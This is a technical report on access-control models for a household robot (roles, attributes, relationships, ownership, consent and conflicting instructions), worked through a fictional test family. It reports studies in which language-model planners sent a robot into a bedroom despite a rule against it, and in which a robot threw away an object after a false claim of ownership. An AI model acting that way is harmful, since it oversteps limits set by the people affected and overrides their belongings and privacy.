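| Age of the person | 78.1% on average | Younger people may be less responsible |
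| Person's recent use of the device | 51.7% on average | Misuse loses access, and good use earns more |
| Who else is at home | 43.6% on average | The owner can supervise |
| Current state of the device | 23.7% on average | A camera that is off needs no further control |
| Location of the device | 81% for live video | Bedrooms and bathrooms are private |
| Time of day | 68.4% for playing music | Other people need rest |
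| Location of the person | 68.4% for rules that control lights | People outside the house have no need of them |
| Cost | Similar for all actions | Electricity, or the price of a purchase |

Participants often used age as a stand-in for competence, and one rejected it outright in favour of how capable the person was. They also disagreed about how their own presence at home should affect permissions. Some would allow more while they were there to supervise, while others would allow less because a guest could ask them instead. A default that relaxed the rules whenever Ana was home would suit only the first group.

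About 19 people answered for each action, so one person's answer can change the figure for that action by five percentage points. It has less effect on the averages over all 22 actions. The participants imagined that they owned the devices and had the relatives in the questions, and He and colleagues told them to assume that the system always identified people correctly. They all answered as the owner, so the survey can't show what a teenager or a babysitter would consider fair.

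The 2018 survey also didn't ask about robots, and Wang and colleagues describe research on access control for home robots as quite limited. In *PAIR* (2026), participants wrote requests for a two-armed robot on wheels that could move objects, use appliances and control smart devices remotely. Such a robot could still operate the lights, locks and cameras covered by the survey, as well as objects and appliances that aren't connected to a network.

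### How many roles a home needs

Other studies support roles but differ on which ones to use. *KRATOS* (2019), which presents an access control system for homes with several users, summarises earlier work in which people suggested role-based control themselves. They also wanted separate roles for devices in private rooms, and limits by time and place for temporary users. *Smart Home Beyond the Home* (Tabassum, Kropczynski and colleagues, 2020) cites an interview study in which people thought in terms of adult residents, children and guests.

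Tabassum and colleagues surveyed 163 device owners and found that almost half (47.8%) already shared remote access to at least one device with someone who lived elsewhere, usually for safety. Of the 105 who shared or wanted to, 83.8% named a family member and 18.1% a neighbour. The 2018 defaults from He and colleagues, which limit visitors' access to the time they spend in the house, would block much of this sharing. The two surveys' results may differ because Tabassum and colleagues asked people to name someone they would choose to trust, while He and colleagues described a neighbour whom participants didn't know very well.

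*Contextualizing Interpersonal Data Sharing in Smart Homes* (He, Reitinger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,992 people about sharing data from their devices with 11 kinds of recipient. Based on the answers, the recipients fell into three groups: long-term residents, domestic workers, and incidental users such as guests and neighbours. The type of data mattered more than the device that collected it, and in almost all situations participants would have been very upset if someone gained access without their explicit approval. The paper also criticises the 2018 survey for not examining which circumstances matter for which people, since a system with settings for every combination of person and circumstance becomes too complicated to use.

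With three roles, 6 people and 20 permissions would need at most 66 entries instead of 106. But the three groups define who may see data, and they put a 12-year-old in the same group as the spouses. If Ana used them for the robot's actions, Dee would share a role with her parents and get the front-door permission.

### EGRBAC: roles for devices and circumstances

The surveys suggest that a home policy should depend on the person, the specific action and the circumstances, but ordinary RBAC doesn't account for circumstances. In 2020 Safwa Ameer, James Benson and Ravi Sandhu proposed a version for smart homes called *extended generalized role-based access control* (EGRBAC). It keeps users, roles and sessions and adds two kinds of role. A *device role* is a named group of permissions, such as those for opening any outside door. An *environment role* is a named situation, such as an adult being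 in the hall, that becomes active when certain conditions hold.

Suppose Ana decides that Dee may have an outside door opened if an adult is standing there with her. She would build the rule in five steps:

1. She creates a device role, *outside doors*, containing two permissions: opening the front door and opening the back door. Locking the doors can go in a different device role.
2. She creates an environment role, *accompanied*, and specifies the condition that activates it, an adult in the hall.
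3. She assigns Dee to the ordinary role young child, as before.
4. She combines the role with the situation to make a *role pair*, (young child, {accompanied}).
5. She links that role pair to the device role *outside doors*.

When Dee asks the robot to open the front door, it looks for a role pair that meets three conditions. Dee's session must include the pair's ordinary role, all the pair's environment roles must be active, and Ana must have linked the pair to a device role that includes permission to open the front door. The robot finds such a pair and opens the door if Ruth is in the hall, but finds none and refuses if Dee is alone. Ana can leave the set of environment roles empty for parents, so their permission holds in any situation.

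Grouping permissions reduces the number of entries but can also grant too much access. If Ana later adds the garage to the device role *outside doors*, everyone linked to that role can have the garage opened. EGRBAC therefore includes constraints that deny a role a permission even if other assignments would allow it. Ana could use one to ensure that no later change gives Dee access to the garage.

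Environment roles can also store the temporary ban that ordinary RBAC couldn't. Ana creates a situation called *door free*, which is active unless a parent has told the robot to keep the front door shut. She includes it in the role pairs for teenager, babysitter, grandparent and young child, but not in the one for parent. When she says "don't open the front door", the situation ends, and the robot refuses both Cal and Dee until she lifts the ban. It still opens the door for Ana when she brings in the shopping. Giving or lifting the ban has to be a separate permission, or Dee could lift it herself.

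This does not help with DINNER TABLE. Ana and Ben have the same role and are in the same room under the same circumstances, so any role pair that admits one of them also admits the other.

EGRBAC also makes ownership rules hard to express. Ana's table lets Dee send the robot to fetch things from bedrooms, including Cal's, but Ana probably meant only Dee's own. To specify this with roles, Ana needs a device role for each bedroom and a separate ordinary role for each person who sleeps in one. Even she and Ben would need separate roles if each had a private drawer. Once everyone has their own role, Ana loses the benefit of sharing roles. To use the single rule "People may have the robot fetch only their own things", a policy must be able to compare facts about the person with facts about the thing.

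## Permissions by attribute and circumstance

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) uses rules that test facts about the person, the thing, the action and the circumstances. For example, "People may have the robot fetch only their own things" becomes a single condition, owner(thing) = person, which also covers anything the family buys later.

*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines the model for US federal agencies. An *attribute* is a name with a value, such as age = 15. When someone makes a request, the system looks up the attributes of that person and of the thing they want to access, adds *environment conditions* such as the time of day, and tests them all against the policy. A rule can be a Boolean combination, which is a set of conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not" that is true or false as a whole.

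Role-based control is then a special case in which the rules test one attribute, the person's role. Ana can keep her table of roles and add conditions only where a role isn't enough. A rule also doesn't have to mention the person. "Allow if the action is stopping" lets the visitor in STOP halt the robot, so Ana doesn't need a role for strangers.

Researchers disagree about whether actions have attributes. Hu and colleagues decided they don't, because an action's only attribute would be its own name. That seems too strict for a robot. If Ana could label vacuuming and blending as noisy, one rule against noisy actions after 21:00 would cover both, along with any noisy skill the maker added later.

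### Three rules for the test household

Ana wants Sam to be able to have the front door opened only on Thursdays from 18:00 to 22:00, and only while in the house. If *p* is the person asking, *a* the action, *t* the thing and *c* the circumstances, the babysitter rule is:

allow if role(*p*) = babysitter and *a* = open and *t* = front door and day(*c*) = Thursday and 18:00 ≤ time(*c*) ≤ 22:00 and location(*p*) = in the house

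Every condition must be true. The table evaluates the rule for three requests that Sam might make on a Thursday.

| Condition | 19:30, from the kitchen | 18:00, from the doorstep | 22:10, from the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam is a babysitter | True | True | True |
| The request is to open the front door | True | True | True |
| It is Thursday | True | True | True |
| It is between 18:00 and 22:00 | True | True | False |
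| Sam is in the house | True | False | True |
| Answer | Allow | Deny | Deny |

When Sam arrives for work at 18:00, the robot refuses to open the door because Sam is still outside, so someone indoors has to ask. When the pizza arrives at 19:30, the robot opens the door, as Ana intended. At 22:10, Ana is late home, and Sam can no longer have the door opened for anyone.

A second rule depends on Cal's age. It lets people have the robot play a film if they are old enough for it:

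allow if *a* = play and kind(*t*) = film and age(*p*) ≥ age rating(*t*)

Cal is 15. If he asks for a film rated 15, the last condition is 15 ≥ 15, which is true, and the robot plays the film. For a film rated 18, the condition is false and the robot refuses. If the robot works out ages from dates of birth, it will start playing films rated 18 for Cal on his eighteenth birthday without anyone editing the policy.

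The third rule rewrites the one Ana built in EGRBAC, which requires an adult in the hall before a young child can have an outside door opened:

allow if *a* = open and kind(*t*) = outside door and age(*p*) < 12 and someone in the hall is 18 or over

If Dee asks while only Cal is in the hall, the last condition is false, because he is 15, and the robot refuses.

### HABAC and EGRBAC compared

*An Attribute-Based Approach toward a Secured Smart-Home IoT Access Control* (Ameer, Benson and Sandhu, 2022) defines HABAC, an attribute-based model for the home by the designers of EGRBAC, and compares the two models. HABAC allows a request if the device supports the operation and a single logical formula containing all the family's rules is true. The homeowner or manufacturer sets *static* attributes, such as a person's relationship to the family, and sensors set *dynamic* ones, such as that person's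 location.

| | EGRBAC | HABAC |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on circumstances, such as the time | Yes | Yes |
| Static facts about people and things | Yes | Yes |
| Dynamic facts about people and things | No | Yes |
| Advance ban on giving a role a permission | Yes | No |
| Adding a person | Easy | Complicated |
| Adding a rule | Complicated | Easy |
| Reviewing what a person may do | Easy | Complicated |

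The researchers also worked out how to convert policies between the two models. Apart from the advance bans, any EGRBAC policy converts to HABAC piece by piece. In the other direction, their method can't convert rules that compare two attributes, such as the film rule. Dynamic attributes of people and things are either impossible to convert or need a very large number of roles.

EGRBAC can handle the babysitter rule with a situation called *babysitter in the house*, which works if there is only one babysitter. If Ana hires a second, the situation becomes active when either of them is indoors, so one could phone from home and have the door opened while the other was working. HABAC avoids this because location(*p*) always refers to the person who is asking. The test household has one babysitter, so for now Ana would gain little from the difference.

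With EGRBAC's advance bans, such as the one that keeps Dee from opening the garage, the system can catch a mistaken assignment as soon as Ana makes it. With HABAC, the system can only check when Dee makes a request.

The entries on administration are the researchers' own judgements, since they didn't time anyone doing the work. These judgements fit the household reasonably well. Allowing Dee to open a door with an adult present took five steps in EGRBAC but takes one line here. A new babysitter needs only a role in EGRBAC, but in HABAC needs a value for every attribute that describes people.

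Reviewing a policy is harder because no column lists what Sam may do, but software could compile one. Twenty actions and fifty things make 1,000 combinations. Checking each for every hour of the week, with Sam in or out of the house and an adult present or absent, takes 1,000 × 168 × 2 × 2 = 672,000 decisions. At the speed Ameer, Benson and Sandhu measured, that would take about 16 minutes.

In tests on simulated devices, HABAC took an average of 1.47 milliseconds to make a decision when one parent asked to lock the front door, and 2.05 milliseconds when five people sent requests to several devices at once. These times exclude recognising the speaker and interpreting the sentence. There are no matching times for EGRBAC, but a robot's user wouldn't notice a two-millisecond delay in either model.

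Ameer, Benson and Sandhu concluded that homes probably need a combination of role-based and attribute-based control, and they designed two such models in *Hybrid Approaches (ABAC and RBAC) Toward Secure Access Control* (2022). The first adds dynamic attributes to EGRBAC, and the second adds role-based bans to HABAC. In the second model, a final check would stop Dee from having the oven switched on, whatever rules Ana wrote.

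### When the robot has a fact wrong

All these models assume the attributes are correct. Someone can enter Cal's date of birth once, but the robot has to keep detecting whether an adult is in the hall. Majib and Perera built a system that estimates whether a parent is near a child (*Context Aware Family Dynamics based Internet of Things Access Control*, 2019). It compares the Wi-Fi signal strengths of the parent's device and the one the child is using, and a machine-learning model classifies the devices as near each other or far apart. It also reads the parent's calendar and assumes that a parent with an event in progress is out.

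The system worked in all six demonstrated scenarios. When the parent was in another room, for example, it turned up the television and locked the volume. Six successes can't show how often it would fail in daily use, and some failures are easy to foresee. It would treat a parent who goes out without a phone as still at home, and a parent who takes a video call in the kitchen as out.

Wrongly detecting an adult is more dangerous than missing one. If the robot misses Ruth in the hall, Dee has to wait, but if it detects an adult who isn't there, it opens the front door for a six-year-old on her own. Children also ask repeatedly. If the robot wrongly detects an adult 5% of the time, its errors are independent, and Dee asks ten times while she is alone, the chance that the door opens at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A phone left on the hall table would be worse, because it could cause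 the same error every time.

Hu and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: giving an attribute a confidence score based on how reliable its source is, how recent the information is and how often someone checks it. Ana's policy could then require high confidence that an adult is present before the robot opens a door, and less before it turns on a lamp.

When an attribute is undefined, HABAC treats any condition that uses it as false, which normally leads to a refusal. This is safe for doors but can block harmless requests. In one of the HABAC examples, children may use operations labelled kid-friendly at certain times. When the researchers tested a child's request to turn on the television, the system refused, and they attributed this to it being Monday morning. But their settings don't label "on" as kid-friendly, so the system would also have refused on a Saturday afternoon. Their later hybrid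 example does include the label.

A rule that uses "not" can grant permission when an attribute has no value. In the hybrid example, teenagers may unlock the front door only if a parent has given them a token. Another rule lets teenagers perform any operation that is *not* a dangerous kitchen operation. Unlocking a door has no value for that attribute, so "dangerous kitchen operation" counts as false and "not a dangerous kitchen operation" as true. Read literally, the policy lets a teenager unlock the front door without a token. The earlier HABAC example avoids this loophole by using "dangerous = false", which is false when the value is missing. Few parents would notice the difference between the two wordings, and the model's designers seem to have missed it here.

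### Rules that combine in unexpected ways

Even with perfect sensors and no missing values, two sensible rules can produce a result nobody wanted. Suppose Sam is 20 and visits on a Saturday. The babysitter rule blocks Sam's request to open the front door. But Sam is an adult, so if Sam stands in the hall and gets Dee to ask, the third rule allows it. Ana used "adult" to mean someone responsible for Dee. She could close the gap by replacing the age condition with a list of relatives, but she would have to notice the gap first.

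The HABAC examples join their rules with "or", so a request succeeds if any rule allows it. Adding a rule can therefore grant permissions but never remove them. The condition "only on Thursdays" holds only while no other rule lets Sam in. If Ana later adds a rule that any adult may have the front door opened, the babysitter rule no longer restricts Sam.

The same structure affects FRONT DOOR. As in EGRBAC, Ana has to attach her temporary ban as a condition to every rule it should restrict, because she can't add it as another alternative in the list. ABAC can also make the ban expire 60 minutes after she gives it, without another instruction.

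### Policies from plain language

Few parents will write logical formulas. Hu and colleagues distinguish a natural-language policy, which people can read, from a digital policy, which a machine can enforce, and they warn that the first may be too ambiguous to translate easily. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Say What You Mean*, gave the translation to a language model. Their system, LACE, works in several steps:

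1. A language model turns a sentence into a structured policy with a subject, a resource, an action, an effect (allow or deny) and conditions.
2. The system turns the policy back into a sentence, and a model checks that it means the same as the original.
3. A logic solver looks for conflicts between policies.
4. When someone makes a request, the system retrieves the policies that seem relevant. An ordinary rule engine handles simple cases, and a language model decides those with vague or complicated conditions.
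5. A separate policy engine checks the language model's decision.

The researchers tested LACE on 500 policies, 200 of them written by language models, and on 1,000 requests that people had labelled as allowed or denied.

| Task | Accuracy across the models tested |
|---|---|
| Writing policies, before checks | 96–99% |
| Writing policies, after checks | 100% |
| Finding the right policy for a request | 70–86% |
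| Deciding, with the right policies supplied | 59–88% |
| Finding policies and deciding | 57–86% |

The best model at deciding, DeepSeek-V3, was right 88% of the time, but its other scores imply that a program that gave the same answer to every request would have been right about 73% of the time. The scores also imply that DeepSeek-V3 made about 80 mistakes of one kind and 40 of the other, but they don't show which were wrongful permissions and which were wrongful refusals. For a front door, the kind of mistake matters more than the total. Newer models may well do better.

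The results support using a language model to write the rules more than using one to apply them. Ana's three rules contain only ages, times and places, so an ordinary rule engine could make every decision once LACE had written them. That would also be much faster, since DeepSeek-V3 took 2.66 seconds per decision, roughly 1,800 times as long as HABAC.

The 100% figure means that the policies matched the sentences people supplied, but those sentences can still be unclear. One of LACE's sample policies lets children under 16 change a speaker's volume with "parental consent between 7 AM and 9 PM". This could mean that children need consent only during those hours, or that they may change the volume only during those hours and only with consent. Another sample refers to "significant temperature changes" without giving a number. A robot could not reliably enforce either policy until someone made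 it more exact.

LACE's conflict checks would also miss Sam's way around the Thursday limit, because they compare policies that cover the same people, and the babysitter rule and the rule for young children cover different people. But they would flag two harmless rules, one letting Sam open the door on Thursday evenings and another on Saturday mornings, because LACE treats permissions whose conditions never overlap as a possible inconsistency.

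Cheng and colleagues asked whether people without technical training could use LACE, but they answered with a case study of their own devices. The case study doesn't show what Ana would say to LACE, or whether she would notice a mistake in the policy it showed her.

### What attributes leave open

Attributes let a policy specify when, where and under what conditions a person may ask for something. That doesn't help in DINNER TABLE, because Ana and Ben ask in the same circumstances.

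Attributes can at least distinguish between two people who share a role. Ana could write a rule that only the person who cooked decides about the table. If Ben cooked, the robot would refuse her request and leave the plates where they are. But this rule removes the conflict by taking away Ana's permission, even on evenings when Ben doesn't care about the plates.

A rule that affects Ana only when Ben disagrees has to test a fact about Ben's instruction. The hybrid example from Ameer and colleagues has a condition of this kind. A child may use the television at the permitted times only if nobody else is using it, so whoever starts using it first keeps it. For the dinner table, "leave it" would have to count as using the table, and someone would have to decide for how long. ABAC can express this precedence rule as a circumstance, but gives no reason to prefer it to any other precedence rule.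 The hybrid example doesn't apply its condition to parents, who may use everything at any time, so it would allow both requests if Ana and Ben wanted different programmes.

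## Ownership, privacy and consent of the person affected

Ana wrote all the policies so far, so even the rule that people may have the robot fetch only their own things applies because she chose it. Buying the robot gave her authority over it, but not over everything it can touch, enter or talk about. For example, owning the robot doesn't entitle her to have it throw away Cal's old trainers.

| What the robot acts on | Example | Who else has a say |
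|---|---|---|
| An object | Throwing away Cal's trainers | Cal, who owns them |
| A room | Fetching a ball from Ruth's bedroom | Ruth, who sleeps there |
| Information about someone | Telling Ana where Ben went | Ben |
| Someone's body | Giving Ruth her tablet | Ruth |

A robot that took this into account would make two checks. The access decision function covers whether person *p* may command the action. The robot would also need the agreement of each person *x* whose belongings, room, information or body the action affects:

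act for *p* only if decide(*p*, *a*, *t*, *c*) = allow, and every affected *x* agrees to *p* having *a* done to *t*

Security models usually reduce the second check to the question of who owns the thing. That works better for trainers than for Ruth.

### Letting the owner decide

*Discretionary access control* (DAC), the owner-decides model that Ferraiolo and Kuhn criticised, comes down to one rule:

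allow if *p* = owner(*t*), or if owner(*t*) has given *p* permission to have *a* done to *t*

Cal could let Ben send the robot to fetch Cal's headphones but not let Dee do so. Ana would also need Cal's permission, even though she is the administrator. People own their clothes, phones and toys at home, so the objection that employees rarely own their files mostly does not apply there.

Owners can still make bad decisions. Dee owns her paints and might ask the robot to bring them to the sofa, so Ana's rules have to apply as well. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *discretionary access control (DAC)* gives the owner's discretion to anyone else with authority over access to the object. In a family, that could mean the parents of a six-year-old.

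Under other definitions in the entry, people who have access to information may pass it on. This makes sharing information riskier than lending an object. Cal can take his headphones back from Ben. But if Ben lets the robot tell Ruth where he went, Ruth can tell Ana, and no setting on the robot can prevent it.

### Relationships between people

Suppose Ana lets parents have the robot search a child's schoolbag. If Dee brings a friend home, Ben can have the robot search the friend's bag too, because the role table records that he is a parent but not whose parent he is.

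*Relationship-based access control* (ReBAC) stores the missing fact. Fong (2011), in *Relationship-Based Access Control*, describes a system that records relationships between people and bases each decision on how the person asking is related to the owner. Each type of relationship is a set of ordered pairs, so parent-of contains (Ben, Dee) but not (Ben, Dee's friend). The schoolbag rule becomes:

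allow if *a* = search and kind(*t*) = schoolbag and (*p*, owner(*t*)) ∈ parent-of

The system can also chain relationships. From (Ruth, Ben) and (Ben, Dee), it can work out that Ruth is Dee's grandmother without Ana entering that relationship.

A relationship may hold only in some contexts. In Fong's medical example, a doctor treats a patient in one case and is only a consulting expert in another, and so may see different records in each. The contexts form a tree, and each context inherits the relationships of the contexts above it. Ana could open a context called "babysitting" in which Sam is Dee's carer, and close it when she gets home. Sam's permission would then last until Ana returned, whereas the babysitter rule ended it at 22:00 even if she was late. Parenthood, recorded at the top of the tree, would hold in every context.

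Fong assumes that each resource has exactly one owner and leaves co-ownership to later work. That assumption excludes shared household items such as the sofa, the fridge and most of the kitchen.

### Things with several owners

Researchers have studied joint ownership mainly through photos on social networks. Whoever uploads a group photo decides who sees it, and *Photo Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, by Such, Porter and colleagues, points out that this decision can harm the privacy of the photo's other owners. A home robot's camera could take jointly owned pictures all day.

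In *Collective Privacy Management in Social Networks* (2009), Squicciarini, Shehab and Paci proposed an auction to decide whether a shared picture should be public or private, and built a prototype for Facebook. People earn credits by posting pictures and tagging those involved, then bid credits on the outcome they prefer. The outcome with the higher total wins. Anyone whose bid changed the result pays a Clarke tax, a charge equal to the net loss their bid caused everyone else.

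Suppose the robot has filmed the family dancing in the kitchen. Ana bids 3 credits to send the video to friends, Ben bids 2 to send it, and Cal bids 4 to keep it private. Sending wins by 5 to 4. Without Ana, privacy would have won by 4 to 2, so she pays 2. Without Ben, it would have won by 4 to 3, so he pays 1. Cal gains nothing by exaggerating, because if he bid 6, he would win but pay 5 for a result worth 4 to him.

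The tax works less well against people who cooperate. If Ana and Ben each bid 5, either bid alone beats Cal's 4, so neither bid changes the result and neither person pays. Ulusoy and Yolum (2021) warn that a group can repeatedly override one person's privacy this way. They also doubt that people would bid separately on every picture. In their earlier design, *PANO* (Ulusoy and Yolum, 2018), software agents bid for their users. But in a family where the parents usually agree, Cal could still lose every time.

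Most household objects need simpler rules. Any owner could have the robot use a shared object, but all owners would have to agree before it threw the object away or sent a video to people outside the home. Neither rule solves DINNER TABLE. If any owner can decide, Ana and Ben both still have permission. If both must agree, the plates stay on the table whenever either objects. Ben then gets his way because he wants nothing to happen, even though his claim to the table is no better than Ana's.

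### Robots that learn who owns what

To follow any of these rules, a robot has to know who owns each object, and families rarely label their belongings. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) presents a system that learns from people's corrections. It stores rules that forbid actions, exceptions for particular objects, and a probability that each person owns each object. If it gives a wallet a 75% chance of having an owner, a rule against throwing away owned things has a strength of 0.75. The robot won't throw the wallet away if that strength exceeds a threshold set by the user.

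The system also infers owners from prohibitions, using Bayes' rule:

P(*A* owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | *A* owns it) × P(*A* owns it) / P(forbidden)

For example, suppose a robot is about to throw away a cap. It estimates a 30% chance that Cal owns the cap and, independently, a 40% chance that Ben does. Someone says "don't throw that away" without giving a reason. If the only relevant rule protects owned things, the probability of a prohibition before the instruction was 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. After the instruction, the chance that Cal is an owner rises to 0.30/0.58, about 52%, and the chance that Ben is rises to about 69%. These can add up to more than 100% because the system allows for joint ownership.

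In simulations with 20 coloured blocks and three people, the rules the system learned predicted permissions with 99.5% accuracy when it knew all the owners and received a permission for every block. When ownership was uncertain and it received permissions for a quarter of the blocks, accuracy fell to 76.1%. Assuming that everything was allowed would have been 58.3% accurate. In another test, the system had to throw away every block except those protected by rules it hadn't yet learned. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a system that assumed it could throw away anything.

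Tan and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a real robot, a Baxter. When it tried to throw away a red object, a user said, "No Baxter, that's mine!" The robot then left the other red objects alone, correctly predicting that they also belonged to that user. When a second user ordered it to throw away one of the first user's objects, the robot refused and apologised. But when the second user claimed to be the object's only owner, the robot accepted the claim and threw the object away.

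So a false claim of ownership was enough to overcome the refusal. In the test household, Dee could get Cal's trainers thrown away by saying they were hers. A safer system would treat such a claim as a request to transfer ownership, which the recorded owner would have to approve.

Newer systems are better at identifying owners. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) gave a language model each person's family role, occupation and history of using an object, so that a brief loan wouldn't look like a change of owner. The system asks a question when its estimate is too uncertain. In a simulated home with three residents and 34 objects, it named exactly the right owners 98.8% of the time. It could ask up to 34 questions, so the result depends partly on people answering honestly.

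In *COOL*, Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026) put a related system on a four-legged robot in a real office. The system classes objects as owned, shared or of unknown ownership. It succeeded in at least nine of ten runs on each of five navigation tasks, such as finding a particular person's backpack. In a separate test on sitcom footage, it answered 84% of ownership questions correctly. That fell to 50% when the researchers introduced frequent identity swaps, which shows that tracking ownership depends on recognising people reliably.

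Both systems use ownership to interpret requests such as "bring me my cup", not to refuse anyone. *EgoAsk* (2026) reviews research that also uses knowledge of people's belongings and habits to tidy and set tables. A robot maker could combine these better estimates of ownership with the refusal from 2018, but those estimates depend on a long record of who handled which object, where and when. That record would also help answer Ana's question about where Ben went.

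### Rooms and information about people

Someone can own an object but have no right to send the robot into the room where it lies. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulation, with three multimodal language models planning the robot's actions. A friend asks the robot to help find his ball, which is in someone else's bedroom, and the door is open. Without guidance, the models kept the robot out of the bedroom in 0.7% of trials (1 of 150). When the prompt told them not to enter someone else's bedroom without permission, the figure rose to 71.3%. They respected belongings more often, in 56% of trials without guidance and 100% with the rule. Because the models still sent the robot into the bedroom in more than a quarter of trials despite the rule, the robot needs an enforcement point that can block entry.

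In a broader test, *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presented household scenes with several reasonable actions to ten models used in robotics. These models also tended to rank privacy below safety and people's routines. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with their usual preferences, they chose the wrong action about 80% of the time.

WHEREABOUTS is difficult because the owner of a record may not be the person it describes. Ana owns the robot, and its recordings may sit in her account, so discretionary control could treat them as hers. But the recordings are about Ben, so sharing them should depend on his agreement. He might let the robot tell Ana when he is on his way home, but nothing else. If he took Cal to the doctor, telling Ana where he was would also reveal something about Cal. As with a group photo, one record can affect the privacy of several people.

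Refusing can reveal information too. If the robot usually tells Ana where Ben went but declines today, she learns that he has something to hide. The robot could avoid this by always replying "You'd have to ask Ben" unless he has agreed to share the answer. That would also help with harmless secrets, as in one *LUDIUS* episode where the robot must keep a man's surprise from his fiancée without hinting at it or lying. A partner who deliberately uses the robot for surveillance is a harder problem, particularly if that partner is the administrator.

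Dee is a child, so an adult has to decide how the robot may use her data. In *Is it always watching?* (Bell, Kwesi and colleagues, 2025), 19 adults interviewed in the United States preferred a robot to ask permission each time it used a child's data. Asking every time would be unworkable, because the robot uses Dee's data whenever it recognises her voice. It would be more realistic for the robot to ask only before it stores or shares something about her.

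### Ruth's tablet

In MEDICINE, Ben tells the robot to give Ruth her tablet, and Ruth says she has already taken it. Ana's role table lets Ben have the robot bring the tablet, so the access decision function returns "allow". This permits Ben to command the robot, but Ruth must still consent to taking the tablet.

Ruth's statement "I've taken it" is only evidence that she has taken the dose, not a refusal of consent. If she had said "I don't want it", the robot should have stopped, even if Ben was right that a dose was due. If she had said "Don't bring it", her instruction would have conflicted with Ben's.

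A permission table can't represent this difference. Suppose Ben and Ruth say exactly the same words on two mornings, but Ruth took the tablet at breakfast on the first and is remembering yesterday's on the second. If everything the robot has observed is the same, any table gives the same answer both times, even though the tablet would be a double dose on the first morning and the correct dose on the second.

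Ana could add "dose already taken" to the circumstances, but the robot would then need to know whether it was true, which is what Ben and Ruth disagree about. If the robot always accepts Ruth's word, she has a veto. It should be able to weigh her statement as evidence instead of always accepting or always ignoring it.

The robot needs a probability. Let *q* be the probability that Ruth has taken the tablet, *D* the harm of a double dose and *M* the harm of a missed one. The expected harm is *qD* if she takes the tablet now and (1 − *q*)*M* if she doesn't, so waiting is safer when

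*q* > *M* / (*M* + *D*)

If a double dose is four times as harmful as a missed one, the robot should hold back whenever *q* is above 1/5. The threshold is higher for medicines where missing a dose is more dangerous, and a doctor or pharmacist would have to supply the figures. The formula leaves out Ruth's consent because she can refuse the tablet even if the robot is certain that she missed it.

A short delay usually does little harm, so the robot can gather evidence first. It can check whether today's compartment in the pill dispenser is empty, although an empty compartment shows only that someone removed the tablet. It can ask Ruth when she took it, and ask Ben whether he has a reason to think she didn't. If it is still unsure, it can call a carer or pharmacist. Meanwhile, it should leave the tablet in the dispenser, because Ruth may have taken a dose and forgotten, and putting the tablet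 beside her would make a second dose more likely. Ruth should also have agreed in advance who may be told what the robot finds, since telling Ben that the compartment is full reveals something about her health.

### When the robot contradicts a person's memory

How the robot reports its findings also matters, because people may trust it over their own memory. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, each participant watched a video in which the user remembered a medicine time one hour later than the robot's, and most chose the robot's time. The video had four versions, which varied whether the robot explained itself and how sociable it was. The more sociable robot greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations and showed empathy, while the less sociable one gave only the necessary information. Each participant saw one version.

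Neither difference had a significant effect on whose time people chose or how much they trusted the robot. Their choices varied more with what they thought had caused the mismatch.

| Most likely cause, according to the participant | Participants | Would follow the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The user made a mistake | 63 | 55 (87%) |
| The clocks or time zone changed | 16 | 10 (63%) |
| The robot was at fault | 35 | 16 (46%) |
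| Someone else changed the information | 35 | 12 (34%) |

Of the 35 people in this group, 12 thought someone else had changed the robot's information but would still have taken the medicine when it told them to. With so few people, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 50%. Wang and colleagues' interpretation, that people tend to overtrust robots, may be too strong for this group, because some may have assumed that a partner had corrected the schedule or that an hour's difference was harmless. The participants' average age was 41, so Ruth, who is 79, may respond differently.

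A wrong reminder would be more serious in MEDICINE, where it could lead to a second dose. If a faulty sensor made the robot announce "You haven't taken your tablet", Ruth might believe it. If the robot instead said "The dispenser shows today's tablet still inside. Shall we look?", she would have the same evidence and could check it.

### If Ruth's memory is failing

Ben might reply that Ruth's memory is getting worse and that he has legal authority over her medical care. Many legal systems let one person make medical decisions for another who can no longer make them. If Ben has that authority, his consent may replace Ruth's. The robot could store this authority as a relationship that holds only in the context of her medical care, so that it wouldn't also let him send the robot into her bedroom. Ana shouldn't be able to record the relationship without proof, because she could then use her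 role as administrator to transfer control over Ruth's body to Ben.

Even with legal authority, Ben wouldn't be entitled to have a robot force a tablet on Ruth if she pushed it away. A person would need to calm her, find out what is wrong and take responsibility for what happens next.

Ben's authority also wouldn't establish whether Ruth had taken the tablet. Her poor memory makes her statement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make Ben's belief more reliable, especially if he wasn't at breakfast. Suppose the robot gives her statement so little weight that it considers both possibilities equally likely. Then *q* is 1/2, still well above the example's threshold of 1/5, so the robot should check the dispenser before it brings her anything.

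## Choosing between two permitted instructions that conflict

In MEDICINE, the robot can check the pill dispenser. In DINNER TABLE it has nothing to check, because Ana and Ben agree on the facts and want different things. Suppose Ana says "clear the table" at 19:30. At 19:31, when the robot has taken two plates to the kitchen, Ben says "leave it". The access decision function allows both instructions, so the robot still doesn't know whether to pick up the third plate. It needs a second function to choose between them:

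choose(instruction 1, instruction 2, history) = instruction 1, instruction 2 or neither yet

When two permitted instructions conflict, a precedence rule determines which one the robot follows, based on a record of who gave each instruction, when they gave it and what the robot has done since. The rule can also return "neither yet", which lets the robot stop and ask.

### Rules based on time or rank

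A shared account follows the rule "last command wins" by default. This works well when one person changes their mind, because nobody else loses by it. The rule is harder to justify when two people give conflicting commands, because Ben may have noticed something Ana hadn't, or he may just have spoken second.

Under the opposite rule, the first command holds until the person who gave it releases it. If Ana tells the robot to clear the table and Ben then says "Leave it," the robot finishes clearing. Programmers use a similar device, called a lock, to stop two programs from changing the same file at once. The rule suits tasks that end by themselves, such as Ana's, which ties up the table for only ten minutes. "Leave it" has no natural end, so if Ben had spoken first and then gone to bed, Ana couldn't have had the table cleared for breakfast. His hold would need an expiry time, and even then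 he could reserve the table at lunch to stop Ana from having it cleared at dinner.

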